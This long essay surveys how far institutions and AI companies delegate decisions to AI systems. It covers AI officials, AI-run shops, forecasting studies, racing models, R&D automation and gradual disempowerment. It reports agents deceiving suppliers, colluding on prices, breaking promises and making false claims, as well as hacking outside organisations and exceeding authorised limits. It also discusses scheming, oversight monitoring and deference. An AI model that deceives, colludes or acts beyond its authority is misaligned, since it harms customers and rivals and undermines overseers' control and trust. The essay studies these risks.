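Some institutions were giving AI systems official posts while nuclear-armed states were promising that humans would make launch decisions. Albania announced an AI minister, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate an AI board observer, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund a voting AI board member. These AI systems may decide very little despite their senior titles.

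### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's public services website. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet, responsible for managing public procurement and keeping corruption out of it. The government won 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, the Greek news site Dnews reported.

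The vote did not legally make Diella a minister. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a ministerial structure the constitution does not provide for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

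The court held that it could not review the decrees as legislation because they address one person, Rama, and set no general rules. It therefore never ruled that the appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Diella remains in operation.

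According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court nonetheless found that Diella has no legal personality, cannot act independently and does not belong to the Council of Ministers. It described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data faster. Such a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace an official's powers, and the official is responsible for anything done through it.

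None of these accounts mentions a contract that Diella awarded or a bid that it rejected. Its documented work is clerical and consists of 36,000 sealed documents that it produced before its appointment.

Officials could still give Diella effective authority by routinely signing whatever it recommends. Whoever controls its data and criteria would then hold much of that authority. According to 24 Ore's summary of an investigation by the OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, prosecutors suspect the heads of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. No court has convicted them, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. But the case shows a weakness in the plan, because someone who can alter the ranking of bids no longer needs to bribe the official who signs the contract.

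### Seats on boards and in a cabinet

In February 2024, International Holding Company, a very large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a board observer, which can contribute to the discussion but has no vote. In June 2025, the ruler of Dubai, who is also prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the federal cabinet in January 2026. The system would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies.

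Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in autumn 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would vote on its board. Such a vote may rarely change a board's decision. On a board with six human members and one AI member, the AI system's vote decides the result only if the people split three to three. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 31% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of supporting the chair's proposal, as on many boards, it happens about 1.5% of the time.

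The system could have much more influence before the vote, by writing the analysis that the other members read. To measure this influence, outsiders would need to know how often members changed their minds after reading the analysis, which minutes that record only the final votes would not show.

### What directors may hand over

Company law in most places would not let an AI system replace the pump maker's directors. German law requires a company's managers to be human, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires the same of directors. British law requires at least one human director, and an AI system without legal personality could not fill the other seats either.

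Directors can delegate much of their work, including many decisions, to employees, contractors and software, but they still have a duty to supervise it. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, English courts held that directors who delegate must still understand the business well enough to oversee it. British directors must also exercise independent judgment, which is hard to reconcile with a standing promise to do whatever a system recommends.

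The rules on expert advice come closest to covering AI advisers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, but the statute refers to a "person", so it is unsettled whether software qualifies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that managers may rely on legal advice only if they gave a qualified, independent adviser all the facts and checked whether the answer was plausible. If courts applied that test to AI, a director who approved an AI's plan without reading it would have no defence.

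The company is normally responsible to outsiders for what its system does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Directors may then have to compensate the company if they neglected their duties. The pump maker's directors would not be liable merely because a €30 million plant in Brazil failed. But if they had let a system commit the money without review, a court would ask how they had tested it, what limits they had set and who was monitoring it.

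These rules discourage open delegation to AI more than deference to it. In the opinion piece *Can AI replace the boardroom?*, Armstrong argues that an executive who overrules a system and turns out to be wrong may lose her career, while one who follows it can blame the data. He gives no figures, but the incentive is plausible. A cautious director might read each recommendation, record that she had read it, and approve it.

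### AI systems that run shops

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, proposes that organisations are willing to delegate a decision when they can score the results often, limit the losses, define success and hold somebody responsible. On this view, AI will enter strategy first where performance is easiest to measure, even if other decisions require harder thinking. A company's decision to enter Brazil meets few of these conditions, but running a vending machine meets all four, so it is a natural place to try out an AI manager.

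Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, began with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model found suppliers, ordered stock by email and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But its worst run ended below $500. In one run, a model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Failures typically began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived, from which the model never recovered.

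A later version covers a full simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised a customer a refund but not paid it, misled suppliers to get better prices, and agreed on prices with rival machines. Its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Because they gave no other goal, they left the tradeoff between profit and honesty to the system, which put profit first.

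Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real money in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people restocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into giving discounts, which it agreed to end but started offering again within days. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person.

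In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. The supervisor shared the manager's tendency to please customers, which is some evidence against relying on one AI system to oversee another built on the same model. Anthropic credited the shop's improvement more to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote, than to Seymour Cash.

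In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna chose the stock and hired staff. Luna had more responsibility than Claudius, and choosing what a shop sells comes close to strategy. But people had decided to go into retailing, chosen the city and provided the money.

### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Running a shop tests whether a system can carry out a plan over months. Predicting which plans will succeed is a different skill. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested it in a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Nobody yet knew the outcomes, as with the questions on ForecastBench.

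The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and the researchers turned these into rankings. They also recruited 346 managers to make comparisons from the same information, and three investors with MBAs to rank the projects without using any technology. After the fundraising closed, they measured the rank correlation between each ranking and the result, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The human rankings scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, which means it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly. Combining people with models did no better than the best model alone.

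AI clearly won on a task that investors take seriously. But the outcome measured was money pledged by the public, largely in response to a web page, and language models may be especially good at predicting how people react to text. A project can also raise a lot of money and never make a profit. Three investors are too few to represent the profession, and selecting the best of many models after the results are known somewhat overstates AI's performance, though several other models came close. The evaluators ranked other people's plans and did not have to devise their own.

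Results on broader strategic tasks are more mixed. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a study in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared how people and language models draw analogies between business problems. People often missed useful analogies but rarely misapplied them, while language models found nearly all the useful analogies but also many false ones. In business simulations, Allen and McDonald found large gains overall, but the newest models had become worse at handling uncertainty.

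### A market in which AI chooses every strategy

No firm is known to have handed its whole strategy to an AI system, so economists have to reason about what would happen if firms did. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall (2026) model a market in which every firm does so.

Each firm's system has a catalogue of business models, each a set of activities and the resources they need. The catalogue can hold trillions of entries, including combinations no firm has tried, but only a person can add something that cannot be built from what is already there. The system also has a list of outcomes it can record, such as market share, and a large set of theories, each with a probability, about how choices lead to those outcomes.

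In each period, the system picks the business model with the highest forecast profit over a fixed number of future periods. It then gives more weight to the theories that predicted the result. It gets no data on what the other business models would have earned.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that in such a market, each system's forecasts about what it is doing eventually become almost exactly right, and each choice is the best one according to those forecasts. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Forecasts about untried business models can remain badly wrong, because no result ever corrects them.

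In their example, two firms sell the same product at a price that falls as they produce more. Each can choose low, medium or high output. The last column leaves out random changes in the price.

| Output | Profit the system expects at first | Actual profit if the rival chooses low output |
|---|---|---|
| Low (22.5 units) | 837 | 1,013 |
| Medium (30 units) | 778 | 1,125 |
| High (45 units) | 534 | 1,013 |

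Both systems begin with low output because it has the highest forecast. It then earns more than forecast, so neither system tries another level, even though medium output would earn its firm 1,125 if the rival kept output low. Buyers pay 55 a unit, compared with 40 if both firms chose medium output. Prices stay high because neither system experiments, without the threats of punishment that pricing algorithms can learn.

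A person could break the lock-in by adding a new business model to the catalogue. If the pump maker's system compares only ways of selling pumps, a manager might think of charging farmers for each litre of water instead. But she will search for such an idea only if she expects the firm to gain, which in the model requires

η·δ^d·(2ω − 1)·s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η·(1 − δ^d)·V

On the left, η is the chance that the search finds something, s is the yearly saving from the new business model, and ω is the chance that the market then returns to comfortable profits rather than turning fiercely competitive. The discount factor δ is today's value of €1 received next year, and d is the number of years the systems take to settle again. On the right, K is the cost of searching, φ is the expected cost of disruption or retaliation by rivals, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

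Suppose the search costs €1 million, the disruption costs €0.5 million, and the search has a 50% chance of finding a way to save €2 million a year. If δ is 0.9, ω is 0.8, and the market needs two years to settle, the left side is about €4.9 million. The right side also depends on the firm's current value. A firm that earns €2 million a year is worth €20 million, so the right side is €3.4 million and the manager should search. A firm that earns €10 million a year is worth €100 million, so the right side is €11 million and the manager should leave the system alone.

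The richer firm has more to lose while the systems relearn. The formula assumes that it loses all its profit for those two years, which seems harsh, but if it lost only half, the right side would still be about €6.3 million. The formula also understates the loss when the market turns competitive, because it subtracts only the saving, whereas Neshenko and Ryall describe profits in that case as falling almost to nothing.

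Owners and the public can therefore want different things. If ω is 50% or less, the owner never searches, however large the saving. Yet customers would gain most from a search when competition is fierce. Neshenko and Ryall expect new ideas would have to come mostly from new entrants, who have no existing profits to protect, or from established firms with cheap capital, which can wait.

How well this model applies to real firms depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can sense that something is missing from the catalogue and AI systems cannot. Neshenko and Ryall admit that this is their most disputed claim and that the gap may be temporary. If a firm let its system propose entries from outside the catalogue, the special role for people would shrink. The second is that the market settles soon enough to matter. The proof shows that it settles eventually, but sets no limit on how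 long that takes. A system that reprices goods every minute could lock in within a week, while one that picks a business model once a year might not do so in the firm's lifetime. Firms that delegate would not be the only ones to get stuck, since human managers also learn only from what they have tried.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide decisions with an AI system when they are free to choose. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. As an adviser, the model proposed a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move that the player had drafted. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who could not stop it. On every turn, players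 could choose to act alone instead.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of offers made with AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gains, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% of players would choose no AI. The last row compares each kind of help with groups playing without AI, who captured about 54% of the maximum possible gain. People liked the adviser best, but only the delegate seemed to help much. Zhu and colleagues explain this by what players did with the advice. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposed offers, more often making trades smaller than larger, and only about 30% of players revised an offer after the coach commented on it.

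The delegate's advantage is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.033, but rose to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, so the gain could be due to luck. The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without it. Groups with the delegate captured about 62% of the possible gain, slightly more than the 60% that three AI players achieved in simulation, which also suggests some luck. Players had 60 seconds a turn, and the model took about 10 of those to respond. This left less time to consider the advice, a handicap that the delegate did not have.

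The effects on other players matter most for whether competition would force people to delegate. In games with the delegate, players who made all their own offers each captured 21.8% of the possible gain, compared with 20.1% for those who delegated and 17.9% for players in groups without AI. Strong bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves, and the difference between players who made their own offers and the groups without AI was not statistically significant after correction. Still, there was no sign in the experiment that players who don't delegate do worse when others do. Both sides have to accept a trade, so a better offer from one player's AI system can benefit whoever receives it. There is no such shared gain when two market makers race to trade at the same stale price.

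### Has delegation paid?

The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, about the same as the year before.

Competition may be strong even if companies have measured no profit from AI. In the delegation game, both trading firms delegated even though both earned less as a result. If every company in an industry adopts agents, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Profits may also lag adoption by some years while companies reorganise their work.

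However, the survey does not separate strategy from routine work. A bank whose AI agents answer customers' emails counts as a user of agents, even if its directors make every major decision themselves. Hardly any firms have let an AI system choose their strategy, and no study has yet compared those that have with similar firms that use AI only as an adviser.

There is no good evidence so far that firms that delegate strategy have outcompeted those that do not. The organisations that gave AI systems official posts provide little evidence on this question, because a faster rival cannot put the Albanian government or a sovereign wealth fund out of business. Claudius lost money, but its owner was willing to cover the losses in order to learn from them. An ordinary shop owner with the same results would probably have closed the shop or replaced the manager.

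## AI companies and the direction of their own research

AI companies are under more pressure than other firms to delegate to AI systems. They get the newest systems first, their staff know how to use them, and their product is mostly software, so they can act on a decision without building a factory. If competition forces anyone to hand over strategic decisions, it will probably be AI companies first. These decisions include which research to pursue, what kind of model to train next, and how much computing power to devote to safety.

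### What it means for Claude to "lead"

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it without a person.

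Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model gives worse answers about long documents, and Claude runs the experiments and writes a fix. This is AL4 work, but a person chose the problem. The AI makes that choice only at AL5. The 26% therefore measures how much execution Anthropic has delegated. Anthropic says it has not yet delegated the choice of what to work on.

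The share could rise this fast without a sudden jump in Claude's abilities. Suppose a typical task has 50 steps, and a person must take over whenever Claude gets one wrong. Claude finishes fewer than 1% of tasks without help if it gets 91% of steps right, and about 25% if it gets 97.3% right. Steady improvement can therefore move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 within a few months.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models overstated Claude's share, they would do so in both months, so this bias alone would not explain the rise. But some of the rise could be spurious if staff began to write more about Claude's part in their work, and outsiders can't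 check whether they did. In January, Toner, Beers and colleagues had already noted in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

People at Anthropic still wrote the prompts, supervised the work and divided the computing power. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the share used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs little computing power. How much to devote to safety is a value tradeoff as well as a strategic decision, and none of the accounts of the index suggests that Claude made it.

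The people who make such choices see little of the agents' work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system flags one or two in every thousand of their transcripts, about 100,000 a week, and sends about 50 of those to people, who therefore read at most about one transcript in a million this way. People see more of the agents' work in the course of their own, but they probably rely heavily on the agents' reports on the last project when they choose the next one.

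### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had made a similar claim on 6 September in *Research acceleration*, saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, its agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

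OpenAI also wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Neither company claims that its AI system chooses the direction of research, but Anthropic has tested a smaller choice, the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news's summary of *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, the company's best model picked a better next step than the human researcher did in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

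Choosing the next step in a session is usually a tactical decision, because somebody has already chosen the project. In June, Anthropic thought people were still better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising dead ends. The Decoder reported that the company saw itself on a path where people keep control of direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. On that path, each choice of direction would govern far more work than it does now, much as one set of weights now ranks every American patient waiting for a lung transplant.

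### Research questions without a set answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find a good direction and recognise a dead end. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

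The agents handled all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Both reviewers said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. An AI reviewer in the set-up never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

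The agents gave up individual ideas too early and stuck with the project when they should have started again. A person could have corrected the second mistake quickly by reading the AI reviews on the second day and telling the agent to start again, which would still have left it four days. This is a good argument for delegating execution to AI while humans choose the direction, because a few human decisions in a week might greatly improve the result and take almost no time.

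The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on a repeat of one task. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom the team surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which was too pessimistic about the agents' engineering.

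It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If a company can improve its models mainly by working towards measurable targets, agents could do most of the research while people make a few large decisions about the targets.

### The argument for deferring to AI

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that it will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" not to defer to AI systems on more and more decisions. Under full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, make the strategic decisions, and manage outside dangers such as rival projects and terrorists.

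Redwood Research thinks that AI systems only as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. Suppose people spend one week choosing a project that then takes 30 weeks. A rival that lets AI choose instantly saves about 3% of the time. If AI cuts the 30 weeks to one, the week of human choice is half of the total, so the rival finishes in half the time and Lee's argument about the factory fails.

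Faster thinking would not shorten the time spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, though. If that waiting takes up 10 of the 30 weeks, the total falls only to about 12 weeks, and the human choice takes up about 9% of it. The pressure to delegate the choice of direction therefore depends on how much research has to wait for computing power. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but a company reviews code far more often than it chooses a new direction.

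Redwood Research recommends deferring first to systems that are only slightly more capable than necessary to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy. It expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme (secretly work against the people in charge), easier to oversee and less able to seize power. These systems would already work very fast, so developers would have little reason to start with more intelligent ones. The first systems would help decide whether to build more capable successors.

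Besides not scheming, the systems would have to pursue people's interests even in work that nobody can check, and show good judgment where they get little or no feedback. They would also have to let some group of people, perhaps part of the US government, correct them. They wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as they were good enough to make each new generation more trustworthy. Redwood Research is fairly confident that this kind of self-correction is possible but unsure how hard it would be.

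Keeping AI systems trustworthy would also take time. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that puts no effort into trustworthiness, and the two would otherwise be equally fast. If the company puts half as much effort into trustworthiness as into capability, it moves at two-thirds of the rival's speed and loses its lead in nine months. If it puts equal effort into each, it loses its lead in six months. Redwood Research guesses that, with a lead of about a month, well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, partly because they could find ways to gain more time.

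People would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. In Drexler's proposal, people also choose the strategy. Redwood Research allows for a transition in which people make the strategic decisions because AI systems are not yet good enough at them, but it expects human work to become uncompetitive soon afterwards.

This division is hard to maintain because strategic decisions also involve value tradeoffs. Redwood Research suggests, for example, that the systems could gain time by sabotaging foreign adversaries. Such sabotage could start a war, so deciding on it means choosing how much risk of war to accept for a few more months. People who had handed over strategy but kept the long-run questions might have no say in that choice, even though it could determine whether they ever got to answer those questions.

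Before deferring, a company would also have to test the system's judgment, which is as hard for research direction as for other strategic decisions. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had spent months on each question, and got two results. Redwood Research accepts that testing could be difficult and that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". It would much prefer more time, and favours a rushed handover only if nobody can get it. The case for deferring soon therefore depends on whether rivals can slow down.

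### Who slowed down in 2026

In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but doubted the companies could make an enforceable agreement (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work.

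| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

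These dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios and the Associated Press. Each pause followed problems with the company's own systems. OpenAI first paused after finding that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused after disclosing in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks, but not that it would do so to match a rival's pause.

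Neither company appears to have published how much progress it lost by pausing. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. If OpenAI was moving at a similar pace, it would have lost about as much progress by stopping everything for two weeks as it would have lost in four weeks earlier, but it stopped only some of its training. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters. But Hong's later tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI was soon developing new models again.

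OpenAI's rivals did not stop in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, five days after OpenAI's broadest pause became public.

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and within days OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. No company had agreed to slow down by then. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would safely set the pace themselves, while President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

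On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and its best guess was that help from AI did. The doubling may not extend to messier tasks, and Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail. The result gives no sign of a slowdown, but most of the year came before Amodei's essay, so it does not show that Anthropic sped up after calling for one.

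Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted that METR thought AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that progress could accelerate further by default. This fits the other evidence that companies have delegated the execution of research to AI much more than its direction.

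In June, Anthropic argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. That may be true of a long pause, but Anthropic also benefits if people believe it. By November it was preparing a public share offering, possibly the largest ever, which gave it another reason not to fall behind. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether a company that slowed for a year would fall behind.

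### Why each company wants to stop second

Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two firms to explain why companies that would all prefer a pause may still race. Each firm keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever.

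In the delegation game between trading firms, each firm did better by delegating, whether or not its rival did. Here, a firm's best choice can depend on its rival's. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and λ the rate at which disaster threatens. While α is larger than λ, a firm gains by continuing. Once λ is larger, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival soon stops too. If the rival continues, the danger remains and the firm that stopped loses business.

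When each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both stop no later than the point where λ reaches α. Neither needs to fear stopping there, because its rival will see that it has stopped and has no reason to continue alone.

If the news takes time, the first firm to stop loses business until its rival finds out. Each would therefore rather stop second, and may wait for proof that the other has stopped. In an example where the rates stay constant, both firms may race until disaster if the average delay is longer than

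(λ − α + β) / (r·α)

Here β is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit, and r is the rate at which firms discount the future. Fudenberg and Koh use λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If these are rates per year, the limit is 15 years. At this level of danger, disaster would occur after an average of one year of racing, so even slow monitoring gives a firm a reason to stop first if it knows its rival is rational.

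The problem is much harder if each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Two rational firms could still agree to stop on the same day, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Faster monitoring helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival learns sooner that it has stopped. But it also gives firms a reason to break an agreement to stop together, since each can keep going briefly until it has proof that the other stopped. The table uses the same example and assumes each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

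| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop together immediately, or race until disaster |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Can stop, with a limit on the chance that they race until disaster |

Moderately fast monitoring can therefore be worse than slow monitoring when trust is low. Even with instant news, two rational firms at this level of trust could have up to a 30% chance of racing forever in the model. If each firm instead saw a 50% chance that the other was rational, that limit would fall below 0.3%.

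Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could shorten the delay by telling rivals when a company stops training. The evaluators could do this without revealing how the company trains its models, the kind of detail Anthropic redacted from METR's report. But they can't assure a company that if it stops first, its rival will follow.

Real companies can also restart, as OpenAI did in August, but the model assumes that they stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could help firms agree to stop earlier or could keep them racing for longer. The model also assumes that both firms know how large the danger is. If one company thought that λ was still below α, it would continue even with instant news and complete trust in its rival.

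## Gradual loss of control while people keep formal authority

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms race because each repeatedly decides not to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without ever making such a decision, and without any AI system rebelling. People would keep their votes, shares and board seats, but governments and companies would come to need them less and so pay them less attention.

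### Why institutions serve people now

The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on them. Companies need workers who will stay, governments need taxpayers and soldiers who will obey, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern economy or state work without it.

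AI could remove the need for people's work and judgment. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 60 of them from workers' wages and spending. If half the workforce strikes for a month, the government loses 2.5 units, or 2.5% of a year's revenue, and more if idle factories also pay less tax. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects 200 units a year, only 20 of them from workers. The same strike now costs it about 0.8 units, or 0.4% of a year's revenue, and the factories keep running. The workers can still strike and vote, and they may be richer than before, but the government risks much less by ignoring them.

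Some governments that live on oil revenue already tax their citizens lightly and barely answer to them. Political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to this, and Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always lead to it. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their influence before their government stops needing their taxes.

Soldiers matter for the same reason. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An automated force might have followed the order.

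Competition then favours institutions that rely less on people. A company that replaces slow or expensive staff with AI can undercut one that keeps them, and a state that automates its army may lead worried neighbours to do the same. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. If a company earns more when its customers become addicted to its product, an AI manager may find better ways to addict them, and it has no conscience that might make it hesitate.

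Finally, a loss of control in one area causes losses in others. At present, people use some institutions to correct others, as when voters demand laws against dangerous factories. Suppose a few AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. The government may hesitate to regulate them, and the companies' systems may write much of the news that voters read. Voters who might have objected could come to see automated government as normal. Kulveit and colleagues think that if the economy, the state and culture gradually changed in this way, people could permanently lose the ability to influence events or even to secure what they need to live.

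### Why nobody has to choose it

Suppose a ministry tests AI systems carefully and each year hands them a tenth of the decisions that people still make. Every test shows fewer mistakes and lower costs. After 20 years, people make 12% of the decisions. The minister had good reasons to approve each step, but nobody ever asked her whether AI systems should make most of the ministry's decisions.

She still has the legal authority to reverse any of these changes, but she can use much less of it now that the officials who used to do the work have retired and other ministries have built their own systems around the new ones. Taking back one year's worth of decisions might be easy in the second year and very hard in the twentieth.

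Delegation on this scale need not be a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as having meaningful agency if they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They don't have to supervise every action. The paper separates two quantities. H, between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. The other is

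Q = 1 − P(permanent loss of agency | F)

which is the chance that people keep or regain their influence, given some set of circumstances F.

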